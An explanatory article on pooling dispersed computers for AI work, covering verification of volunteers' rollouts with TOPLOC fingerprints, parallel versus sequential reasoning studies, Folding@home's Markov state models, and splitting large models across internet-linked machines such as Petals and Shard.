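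It is hard to say which run of this kind was the largest in 2026. Ruan and colleagues report that Cursor trained Composer 2, a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. That run was far bigger than INTELLECT-2, but a single company ran it and had no strangers' results to check. Of the runs on privately owned computers, the one on Macs is closest to INTELLECT-2 in structure. It was much smaller but had a clearer effect. The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its success rate on unseen questions rose from 29 to 63 percent, though this was one narrow task and the model started from a low level. Adding more Macs would not have helped, because 14 already produced as many rollouts as the B200 could use. One of the Macs was Miahi's own laptop, which stayed in everyday use during the run.

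There is less evidence on whether dispersed training saves money. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) complain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that projects in this field have mostly shown that dispersed training is feasible, without rigorously comparing costs. Ruan and colleagues did compare costs and found that their system processed 21 to 59 percent more tokens per dollar than a tightly connected cluster, but it used data-centre GPUs rented from several providers.

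### Checking results from strangers

A contributor who earns money or credit for each rollout has a reason to cheat, for example by running a smaller and faster model. Faulty results could also damage the model being trained. Running every job twice, as BOINC usually does, at least doubles the computation and works badly for long texts, because two machines often produce different outputs even when both run the job honestly.

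Computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different GPUs and programs add in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny, but one can change which of two about equally likely words the model picks, and all the text after that word may then differ. This can happen even when the deliberate randomness in the model's choices is turned off.

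Scoring the answers avoids this problem, since two different solutions can both be right. Comparing a mathematical answer with the known one takes almost no computation, and testing a program takes little more than a sandbox and a few seconds of processor time. But a correct answer doesn't show how the contributor got it. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar network, in which some contributors put the answer in the first few words of a solution. The solutions became much shorter, because the model no longer had to work out the answer. Whether a score can be trusted also depends on who calculates it. In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines ran the programming tests themselves, and Jaghouar and colleagues list only range and format checks for the reported scores. Templar Research's validators recalculate the scores. Some of SYNTHETIC-2's tasks, such as questions from public forums,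 have no answer that a program can check, so another model has to judge the responses.

Prime Intellect's main check is a compact fingerprint of the computation, described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). A model calculates the probability of every possible next token from a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine picks out the 128 largest numbers in this list, which rounding affects least. It then finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the positions in the list as *x* and the numbers as *y*, and sends its coefficients. The calculation uses whole-number remainders, so it adds no rounding errors. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of what the full lists for 32 tokens would need.

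The validator runs the same model on the finished text and compares its own numbers with the fingerprint. It allows for small differences. Computers store a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a set of digits. TOPLOC rejects the result if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match. In tests, this limit fell well between the honest cases and the dishonest ones:

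| What the contributor ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model on another type of GPU | at most 20 |
| The right model with other software for one part of the calculation | at most 28 |
| The right model with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

Checking takes little computation because the validator already has the whole text and can process it in a single prefill, without slow decoding. In SYNTHETIC-2, checking typically took a twenty-fifth as much computation as producing the text again. Making the fingerprints slowed INTELLECT-2's contributors by about 1 percent. Validators can reduce their work further by checking only a random sample. If they check one file in ten, a cheat who submits 20 bad files has a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of escaping notice, and one who is caught is expelled and loses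 any future earnings. Honest contributors are rarely penalized, with Prime Intellect counting 37 wrongful penalties among SYNTHETIC-2's four million traces. A cryptographic proof would give a stronger guarantee, but Ong and colleagues calculate that one existing method would take about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer.

Fingerprints don't show which model wrote the text. A contributor can have a small model write the answer quickly, run the large model over it once, and send a valid fingerprint. Templar Research saw contributors do this. Both networks therefore also check the probability that the large model assigns to each token, because a smaller model tends to produce words that the large one would not. Text that the large model did write sometimes fails this test too, so Templar Research bans a contributor only when a large share of the sampled rollouts fail.

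Small changes to the model are also hard to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit calculations and 8-bit ones, which contributors may be tempted to use because they need half the memory. Lower precision isn't necessarily harmful if the trainer expects it. Miahi's Macs openly used 8-bit weights, and their probabilities differed from the trainer's by more than 0.2 for only 0.08 percent of tokens. The trainer ignored those tokens whenever learning from them would have widened the gap. Slight further training is also hard to detect, and this is how successive versions of a model differ in reinforcement learning, so a fingerprint may not reveal that a contributor is still using the previous version. An occasional skipped download should do little harm, since the trainer already accepts rollouts that are a few steps old. A contributor who never updated would eventually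 be using a very different model, which the fingerprint should expose.

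## Many short attempts or one long chain of reasoning

The pools described so far divided many separate tasks among their machines. Someone with a single hard problem, such as a theorem to prove, can also use many machines by having each one attempt the whole problem. This works if the model sometimes succeeds in one attempt and someone can recognize a correct answer. It helps little if the problem needs a longer chain of reasoning than any single attempt contains.

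### How the chance of success grows

Suppose each attempt solves the problem with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Coverage is the chance that at least one succeeds:

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At a success rate of 1 percent, 300 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so coverage is 95 percent.

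| Success rate of one attempt | Attempts for 50% coverage | Attempts for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

If each independent attempt has a small chance *p* of succeeding, it takes about 3/*p* attempts to have a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. When *p* is 1 percent, that is 300 attempts, which ten machines could make at once if each had a graphics card with enough memory to generate 32 answers in a batch.

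The formula uses the success rate on a single problem, and an average over many problems can mislead. A model that solves 1 percent of a set of 100 problems might have a 1 percent chance of solving each one, or it might always solve one and never solve the rest. Three hundred attempts would solve nearly all the problems in the first case and no additional ones in the second. Real sets of problems fall in between. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, note that once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more computing.

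### Recognising a success

Coverage is only useful if somebody can pick out the successful attempt. This works best for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a pool can throw away 299 failed proofs without anyone reading them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten new results, each with a Lean version. The company estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000.

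Ordinary written proofs are harder to judge. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI first thought the proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis (*First Proof submissions*, 2026).

Even a fairly good checker can fail when successes are rare. Out of 300 attempts at a 1 percent success rate, about three are right. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, about three wrong answers pass as well, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Making more attempts doesn't lower that share, because the numbers of right and wrong answers that pass grow in proportion.

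Without a checker, the usual method is a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. In experiments by Jwalapuram and colleagues, a vote over five answers did well against automatically designed teams of agents. But the model's most common answer may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A single attempt is right 30 percent of the time, but a vote over 100 attempts is right only about 11 percent of the time. A vote over 1,000 attempts is almost never right, even though about 300 of the attempts are.

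This happens with real questions too. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, tested four small open-weight models on seven sets of questions, with up to 128 attempts per question. As they added votes, accuracy climbed towards 100 percent on some questions and fell towards zero on others. The gains usually outweighed the losses, so the average score still rose.

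Most questions needed few votes. For almost every combination of model, question set and method of choosing an answer, the average question reached its best accuracy with at most half the number of attempts that worked best for the whole set. This is partly because Wang and colleagues count a question the model never gets right as needing only one attempt. Still, an organiser could save a lot of computing by first collecting a few votes on every question, then assigning more machines only to questions where the votes are split.

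### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

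The 4,000 problems are independent tasks, but each attempt is a serial chain of reasoning. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If the failed attempts took as long, working on one problem at a time would take about 12,000 hours, or more than 16 months. With enough machines, all the attempts could finish in about three hours, but adding more would not shorten that time.

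If each group of manuscripts deals with one problem, the model solved or made substantial progress on about 9 percent of the problems. The gain from repeating the run is hard to predict. The model would probably solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never, so the gain would be much smaller than if every problem had a 9 percent chance of success per attempt. In that case, ten attempts at each problem would raise the share to over 60 percent.

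According to Chen, OpenAI warned that some of the results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors. Anyone who ran an open-weight model on thousands of problems would need experts to read whatever a program couldn't check, the same difficulty that Project Glasswing had with security flaws.

Volunteers can't run OpenAI's model because it is closed, but they could divide a list of problems in the same way and run a smaller open-weight model on each machine. The smaller model's success rate per attempt would probably be much lower. Repeated attempts could make up for this only on problems that the model has some real chance of solving.

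### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Some jobs that look serial can be split across many machines. One machine can add a million numbers by adding each to a running total, which takes about a million steps in sequence. Alternatively, half a million machines could each add one pair, then half as many could add pairs of those sums, and so on, until one total remains after 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length of the list, so doubling the list adds one round.

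*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define which problems are inherently serial. The definition is based on circuits made of layers of simple logic gates, where all the gates in a layer work at the same time. For an input of size *N*, the number of gates in a layer may grow as fast as some fixed power of *N*, but the number of layers may grow only as fast as some fixed power of log *N*. A problem is parallel if circuits like this can solve it at every input size. Complexity theorists call this class of problems TC, and any problem outside it is inherently serial.

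Liu and colleagues hypothesise that many important AI tasks, such as reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems move, require more serial computation, and that more parallel computation alone will not be enough. They illustrate this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra solvers would have to wait. Another example is Rule 110, in which eight simple rules determine each row of black and white cells from the row above. Finding the colour of a cell far down the grid generally seems to require working through the rows in order.

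All this assumes that TC is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *N*. When the paper appeared, most experts believed this but nobody had proved it. If the two classes were the same, every problem in P would also have a fast parallel method, though it might need an enormous number of processors.

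Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition concerns the general problem, including its worst cases. A parallel method may still handle most cases that come up in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. For problems harder than those in P, they add, the total amount of work is a bigger obstacle than the order of the steps.

The definition also allows large gains from a pool. If a job of *N* steps could be cut to the square root of *N* rounds (a million steps to a thousand rounds, for example), it could still count as inherently serial, because the square root of *N* grows faster than any power of log *N*. However, the circuits in the definition pass results from layer to layer without delay, which home computers can't do.

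The argument is stronger for physics than for mathematics. Liu and colleagues reason that even a school word problem is a set of calculations that depend on one another, and that harder questions are likely to be serial too. But much of the work on a hard problem is finding an approach, and different machines can try different approaches. Once a machine finds the right one, carrying it out may be a long serial job.

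The theory helps explain why language models benefit from writing out their reasoning. In one pass, a model sends its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can do before it produces a token. Each token it writes allows another pass that builds on the last. A long chain of reasoning is therefore extra serial computation, and it runs only as fast as the machine can write tokens.

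### When voting cannot replace a long chain

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, looked for a task where many short chains of reasoning do far worse than one long one. They used graphs, meaning sets of numbered points joined by links. The model gets the links in random order and must say which of two points connects to the starting point. Here is a small example:

```
Links:     4–9   12–7   1–6   9–2   7–3   11–4   6–12   2–8   3–10   8–5
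Question:  does 1 connect to 5 or to 10?

The same links, sorted into two chains:

 1 ── 6 ── 12 ── 7 ── 3 ── 10
11 ── 4 ──  9 ── 2 ── 8 ──  5
```

Suppose each step of reasoning looks up one point's neighbours. Starting from 1, a model finds 6, then 12, 7, 3 and 10, and has the answer after five steps. A model that stops after two steps has found only that 1 leads to 6 and 6 leads to 12. The rest of the chain could just as well be 2, 8, 5 as 7, 3, 10.

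Starting somewhere else doesn't help. Two steps reveal at most four of the ten links. Each chain has five links, so there is at least one position, such as the third link along, where the steps reveal neither chain's link. Swapping the ends of the two chains at that position gives an equally likely graph that fits every revealed link but has the opposite answer. Any two-step attempt is therefore right exactly half the time, and so is a vote among a million of them.

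In a second kind of graph, short attempts have a small chance of success. Mirtaheri and colleagues built a series of junctions, each with a short route to the next junction, a longer route to the same place, and a dead end. A model that has to take the shortest path, and can't see ahead, must guess at each junction. It has three choices at the first junction and four at each later one, where the unused route back is also open. With *d* junctions, its chance is

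1 / (3 × 4^(*d* − 1))

| Junctions | Chance that one short attempt succeeds | Short attempts for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 in 48 | 143 |
| 5 | 1 in 768 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 1 in 786,432 | about 2.4 million |

Each extra junction quadruples the number of attempts needed, but a model that can turn back from a wrong route needs only a somewhat longer chain. In the experiments, a tiny model trained to explore and backtrack solved every test graph with five junctions. The same kind of model trained to write only the shortest path solved none when it gave one answer per graph. On graphs with three junctions, the results of many short attempts closely matched the coverage formula.

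Three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly on a related graph. They needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning before they did noticeably better than guessing, and voting helped only after that. Once the chains were long enough, adding attempts improved results more efficiently than adding length. Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their conclusions to the graphs they studied, and say that experiments support the idea of reasoning as a series of look-ups, but that it has not been proved.

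Finding out whether two points connect is a parallel problem by Liu and colleagues' definition. Ordinary programs on many machines can join links into short pieces, combine those into longer ones, and finish in a few rounds. The short attempts fail because they are independent and return only a guess. If they returned the links they had found, a merge step could put the chain together. An organiser should therefore check whether the machines could send back partial results that fit together before rejecting a job as serial.

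*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) compared voting with step-by-step reasoning on a task that is mostly bookkeeping. A model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it received one or more of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it gets *t* steps right in a row with probability *p*^*t*. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of a correct total falls below half by the 70th step.

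In the test of voting, Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B received two words per turn. In one version of the test, it wrote out its reasoning before answering. In the other, it answered directly many times, using about as many tokens in total, and the majority answer counted. Voting made the direct answers slightly more accurate, but written reasoning was still far more accurate, probably because the direct answers often shared the same mistake.

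This result comes from one small model on an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also note that a list of numbers can be added in parallel if the whole list is available at the start. The result is evidence about how language models work, and anyone who needed a sum from a pool of computers would use an ordinary program.

### Longer chains and revised answers

Researchers have also compared the two approaches on competition mathematics, science questions and programming, and their results seem to conflict. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found that working in sequence beat voting in 43 of 45 settings. Two papers from 2026 found that it often does no better than voting, or does worse. Much of the disagreement comes from using "sequential" both for extending an unfinished chain of reasoning and for finishing an answer, reading it and writing another.

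Sharma and Chopra tested five open-weight models on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on a set of graduate-level science questions. The parallel method took a vote over three, six or nine separate attempts. The sequential method used the same number of attempts, but the model could read its earlier attempts and build on them. Both methods allowed up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. The largest gain was for Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.7 percent in sequence and 30.0 percent by voting.

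A limit of 4,096 tokens is short for a hard competition problem. A separate attempt that reaches the limit has to answer early or not at all, while the sequential method can continue from where the last attempt stopped. Its instruction began with "Wait, continue your analysis". Part of the gain may therefore come from longer reasoning rather than from correcting finished answers. Consistent with this, the gain averaged across the paper's table was about 19 percentage points on the mathematics problems and 4.5 on the science questions, many of which probably need less working. Liu and colleagues also cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which longer reasoning consistently beat voting with the same number of tokens.

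*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares having models answer repeatedly from scratch with having them revise their earlier answers. Both methods allowed any length of reasoning before each answer. Separate attempts did better on competition mathematics and programming. In programming, this held even when the revising model was given the error messages from its failed tests.

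The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that part of the advantage could come from the vote, or from choosing the program that passed the most tests. Giving the revising models the same help narrowed the gap in programming but didn't close it. The second was that revising makes the input longer. But putting 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem didn't lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, which was 63.2 percent with the code and 62.2 percent without it. The third, and best supported, was that models explore less once an earlier answer is in their input. Their reasoning was much shorter, and they often repeated themselves. On one question whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, with nearly the same working.

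This comparison is also biased toward separate attempts. Gu and colleagues held the number of answers equal, but the revised answers took less reasoning, so the separate attempts used more computing. That is a serious objection for someone who pays by the token, but it matters less for a pool with spare machines, where the main goal is to finish sooner.

To study how models get stuck when revising their answers, Rance and colleagues ran three revising methods with three open-weight models on three sets of mathematics and game problems. In 53.8 percent of the runs, the model settled within the first four rounds on a group of similar answers that it was unlikely to leave. This does no harm if the answers are right, but they estimate that in at least 7.7 percent of these cases the model settled on wrong answers when it could have reached a right one.

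Switching at random between the three models made runs less likely to get stuck. It also raised the share of problems solved by 3.3 percentage points compared with the same number of separate attempts. That figure counts a problem as solved if a right answer appeared at any stage, so the gain again depends on being able to recognise a right answer. Runs that mixed models also abandoned right answers more often. Rance and colleagues didn't test the most advanced models.

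| Study | What the sequential method did | What was equal | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Chopra | Continued from attempts of up to 4,096 tokens | Token limit | Sequential, in 43 of 45 settings |
| Gu and colleagues | Revised finished answers | Number of answers | Parallel |
| Rance and colleagues | Revised finished answers | Number of answers | Neither consistently with one model, sequential with several |

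Together, the studies suggest that a pool should first give each attempt enough room to finish its reasoning, then use its other machines for separate attempts. Revising an answer makes most sense when a different model does it. The answer is only a few kilobytes of text, so volunteers running different models could easily pass it between them, but the rounds of revision would still have to happen one after another.

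### Folding@home

Liu and colleagues suggest another way to deal with a serial problem: replace it with a coarser or approximate one that is still useful. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project that began at Stanford University in 2000, has done this on a large scale. It simulates proteins, the long molecules that carry out most functions in living cells and usually have to fold into a particular shape before they can work.

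A simulation moves every atom forward by about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, and each step needs the positions from the step before. A protein that takes 17 microseconds to fold needs 8.5 billion steps. Predicting exactly where every atom ends up is the kind of physics problem that Liu and colleagues consider inherently serial. But biologists rarely need the exact path of one molecule. They want to know which shapes the protein passes through and how long it usually takes, and many short simulations can answer that:

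1. Volunteers' computers run short simulations from many different starting shapes.
2. A program sorts the resulting shapes into groups of similar ones, called states.
3. It counts how often a simulation that starts in one state is in another after a fixed time, and turns the counts into probabilities.
4. The table of probabilities, known as a Markov state model, predicts what happens over much longer periods than any single simulation covered.

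Suppose a protein has three states: unfolded, halfway and folded. After 100 nanoseconds, an unfolded protein has a 2 percent chance of being halfway and otherwise is still unfolded. A halfway one has a 10 percent chance of being unfolded again, a 5 percent chance of being folded, and an 85 percent chance of still being halfway. If *a* and *b* are the average number of 100-nanosecond periods until an unfolded and a halfway protein fold, then

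*a* = 1 + 0.98*a* + 0.02*b*

*b* = 1 + 0.10*a* + 0.85*b*

The solution is *a* = 170 and *b* = 120. An unfolded protein therefore takes an average of 170 × 100 nanoseconds, or 17 microseconds, to fold, although no simulation lasted longer than 100 nanoseconds.

To estimate the probabilities, a project could run 1,000 simulations from each of the first two states. Together they would cover 200 microseconds of simulated time, which takes about twelve times as much computing as following one protein until it folds. But 2,000 machines running one simulation each would finish in a 170th of the time needed to follow that one protein. About 20 of the 1,000 simulations that start unfolded would reach the halfway state, enough to estimate the probability of that step to within roughly 20 percent. More volunteers would make the estimate more precise.

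The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, so it fails if a state combines shapes that behave differently. If the halfway group mixes two shapes, one about to fold and one stuck, the average probabilities will give the wrong folding time. Each simulation must also last long enough that how the protein reached its current state no longer affects what it does next. A state that no simulation reaches is missing from the model, and someone has to find the halfway shapes before machines can start simulations from them. Projects therefore work in rounds, using the results of one to choose the starting points for the next.

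Averaging over many short runs also fails when the exact path matters. It can't give the state of a particular Rule 110 grid after a million rows, or the result of one long calculation. Most chains of reasoning are like this, since nobody knows the middle of a proof before finding it, and different proofs don't pass through the same states often enough to give useful averages. The closest equivalent is to write down the intermediate claims first. If a mathematician or a model can break a theorem into ten smaller statements that together imply it, ten machines can try to prove them at the same time, and a program like Lean can check that the results together prove the theorem. But if one of the statements is false, the proof has a gap, and the work on the other nine may be wasted.

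## Running one large model across the internet

The best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. A pool of computers can run one by dividing it between several machines. Alternatively, every machine can keep a full copy of a smaller model, and each request can go to a single machine. The smaller model usually answers much sooner, so dividing a large one makes sense mainly when smaller ones can't do the task, as may happen with a long proof.

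### Sending whole requests

Eigen Labs' *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* describes the company's own service, Darkbloom, which sends whole requests to idle Macs and pays their owners. Darkbloom charges 16.5 cents per million output tokens for Gemma 4 26B, half of what Eigen Labs gives as the typical price. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 13 gigabytes, which many Macs can hold. Darkbloom also advertises models of up to 239 billion parameters, which would need about 120 gigabytes and therefore a very expensive Mac.

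Mesh LLM is a free program that pools the computers of a group, or of anyone who joins its public network. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, lists three ways it can handle a request: run it on the user's own machine, pass it to another machine that has the model loaded, or split the model across several machines if it is too big for any one of them. According to its documentation, the program never splits a model that fits on one machine, because passing on a whole request delays only the start of the answer. If a message takes 50 milliseconds each way, the user waits 100 milliseconds longer for the first word, and the rest arrives at full speed. Splitting the model adds network delays to every token.

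The program has also tried a compromise for models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Each machine gets the part of the model that every token needs, plus some of the rest, and answers on its own. In the Conffab talk *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again*, Mesh LLM's maker said this can cause strange failures, such as forgetting basic facts, because each machine lacks parts of the model that it sometimes needs.

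A single machine can also run a model that exceeds its memory by fetching weights from disk as it needs them. Willison (2026) reports that people have run a 397-billion-parameter model this way in 48 gigabytes of memory, and on an iPhone, at 0.6 tokens a second. For each token, the machine has to move gigabytes of weights, whereas machines that split a model between them keep their weights in place and exchange only kilobytes.

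### One token's path through a divided model

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of several thousand numbers for every token, changes the numbers, and passes them to the next layer. Pools usually give each machine a block of consecutive layers, an arrangement that engineers call pipeline parallelism. With 80 layers on four machines, a token's path looks like this:

```
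coordinator ──> layers 1–20 ──> layers 21–40 ──> layers 41–60 ──> layers 61–80
     ↑                                                                  │
     └──────────────────────── result ──────────────────────────────────┘
```

The coordinator, which may be the user's own computer, turns the latest token into numbers and sends them to the first machine. That machine runs its 20 layers, using the key-value cache it keeps for them, and sends the result to the next machine. When the last machine returns its result, the coordinator picks the next token and repeats the process. Because each token depends on the one before, at most one machine works on the answer at a time.

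The time per token is the sum of all the computing and all the network delays:

time per token = (*k*₁*c*₁ + *k*₂*c*₂ + …) + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + …)

Here *k* is the number of layers on a machine, *c* is the time that machine takes per layer, and each *d* is the delay of one trip between machines. Suppose the 80 layers take 50 milliseconds in total and each of the five trips takes 30. Each token then takes 200 milliseconds, so the speed is 5 tokens a second. Infinitely fast GPUs would raise this only to 6.7. Spreading the layers over eight machines would add four trips without reducing the total computing time, and the speed would fall to 3.1.

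*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of Petals, a system of this kind, under controlled network delays. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters on three machines, took 437 milliseconds per token when the delay was negligible and 637 when the round-trip delay was 100 milliseconds. The extra 200 milliseconds matches four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds: one to the first machine, two between machines, and one back. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits a second made no difference for short texts. Even for a model the size of GPT-3, the numbers for one token take only 24 kilobytes, which a 100-megabit connection sends in 2 milliseconds.

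### Why each layer stays on one machine

Data centres often divide every layer as well, so all the GPUs work on the same layer at once. This can speed up a single answer, because each GPU reads only its share of the layer's weights. But the GPUs must combine their results before they can start the next layer. GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has 78 layers. Even with one exchange per layer, a 30-millisecond delay per exchange would add up to 2.3 seconds per token.

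The method works well over short cables. *GLM 5.2 on 4x GB10s*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, describes splitting the layers across four small desktop AI computers joined by direct 200-gigabit links. The computers generated 19 to 20 tokens a second for a single request. A small group with its machines in one room may therefore do better than a larger group spread over a continent.

### Petals, Parallax and BloomBee

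Volunteers have been sharing large models in this way since 2022. *Petals* (2022) describes how a user's computer finds a chain of machines that together hold all the layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* gives top speeds of 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 70B and 4 for Falcon 180B. In less favourable conditions, Borzunov and colleagues got 0.83 tokens a second running BLOOM on 14 personal and university machines in Europe and North America. That was still over four times the best speed they calculated for one GPU that had to keep loading the weights from ordinary memory.

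Later systems choose more carefully which machine holds which layers. *PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that uses as few machines as possible for each copy of the model and keeps each copy within one region. For every request, it picks the fastest available chain, which may combine machines from different copies. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model on seven gaming cards, it completed up to 3.6 times as many requests per second as HexGen, an earlier system, and 1.58 times as many on average. The cards were in data centres only about 10 milliseconds apart, so the test is weak evidence of how the scheduler would perform across homes on opposite sides of a country. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues) uses a formula like the one above to assign layers and choose chains.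 In tests with clusters of unequal machines, this method cut the average time per token by 60 to 80 percent compared with Petals' own rules.

BloomBee, an extension of Petals, is for bulk jobs in which nobody is waiting for a particular answer. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three machines in California, New Jersey and Canada. With 32 requests at once, BloomBee generated 108 tokens a second in total, or about 3.4 per request, compared with 89 in total for Petals. Most of the gain came from splitting the requests into smaller groups, so that a GPU could process one group while another group's data was in transit. Compressing the data added a little more speed. On simulated links of 20 megabits a second, BloomBee generated 67 tokens a second,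 1.76 times as many as Petals.

### Drafting several tokens at once

None of these methods removes the network delay from each pass through the model. Speculative decoding makes each pass produce more than one token. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. Because the drafted tokens already exist, the large model can check them all in a single pass, just as it processes a prompt during prefill.

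Suppose the text so far is "The court", each word is one token, and the small model drafts "ruled that the law was". The large model would also have produced "ruled that the", but its next word would have been "company". The coordinator keeps the first three drafted words, adds "company" and discards the rest. One pass has produced four tokens instead of one. If the large model always picks its most likely token, the text is the same as it would have produced on its own.

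If each drafted token is right with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the small model drafts *K* tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − *a*^(*K* + 1)) / (1 − *a*)

The table applies this to the earlier example of 200 milliseconds per pass, with eight drafted tokens. It leaves out the time spent on drafting and on the extra computing.

| Drafted tokens that are right | Tokens per pass | Tokens a second |
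|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 80% | 4.3 | 22 |
| 95% | 7.4 | 37 |

The gain from drafting therefore depends on how predictable the text is. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports speed-ups of 1.9 times on news summaries and 2.6 times on programming tasks. The method checks less important tokens more leniently, so its output can differ from the large model's. The test machines had very fast links. The gain could be larger over the internet, because the tokens accepted in one pass share that pass's network delay. Mesh LLM's documentation reports a gain of 38 percent on code, where the large model accepted 75 percent of the drafted tokens.

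### How Shard reached 30 tokens a second

In June 2026 leyten, in *Shard*, reported running GLM-5.2 on seven GPUs in six US states. Six of them held 13 layers each. The seventh, in Washington state, was the coordinator and ran a small model with 9 billion parameters to draft tokens. The speed rose in steps:

| Change | Tokens a second |
|---|---|
| One token per pass | 1.87 |
| The small model drafts several tokens per pass | 1.99 |
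| The last machine replies directly to the coordinator | 2.94 |
| Several passes overlap | 16.6 |
| The small model drafts faster | about 30 |

Drafting alone barely helped, probably because the small model was slow. It took about 50 milliseconds per token, so drafting eight tokens would have taken 400 milliseconds, more than half the duration of a pass. The next change was to send results back directly instead of through the chain, which cut the number of trips per pass from 12 to seven.

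The largest gain came from no longer waiting for each check to finish. While one group of drafted tokens is still being checked, the coordinator drafts the tokens that would follow and sends them off too. Several groups then move through the chain at once, which keeps all the machines busy. Each group takes as long as before to pass through the chain, but the results come back in quick succession. If the large model rejects a token, the later groups were drafted from wrong text, so the coordinator has to discard them and start again from the correction. The method therefore depends even more on good drafts than ordinary speculative decoding does.

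With the network delay mostly hidden, drafting became the bottleneck. At 50 milliseconds per token, the small model could draft at most 20 tokens a second. Much of that time was spent issuing instructions to the GPU one by one. leyten recorded the sequence of instructions once and had the GPU replay it, which cut drafting time to 13 milliseconds per token. At 30 tokens a second, a new token appeared every 33 milliseconds, slightly less time than a message needed to cross the slowest link.

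That is fast enough for a person to read along. For comparison, vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes running the same model on 24 data-centre GPUs, with a target average of at most 20 milliseconds per token, or at least 50 tokens a second for each user.

### Home hardware and lost machines

Six of Shard's seven GPUs held the model. These were RTX PRO 6000s, which are professional cards rather than typical home hardware. Each has 96 gigabytes of memory and costs thousands of dollars. At four bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up at least 372 gigabytes. It would take at least 12 machines with 32-gigabyte gaming cards to hold the model, and the number of trips per pass would rise from 7 to 13.

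leyten's other test was closer to what volunteers own. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ran at about 40 tokens a second on three RTX 4090 gaming cards in different states, plus a coordinator. Moving the coordinator nearer to the other machines cut the time for one lap from 174 to 102 milliseconds and raised the speed from 28.8 to about 40 tokens a second. An organiser who can choose between volunteers should therefore pay attention to where they live.

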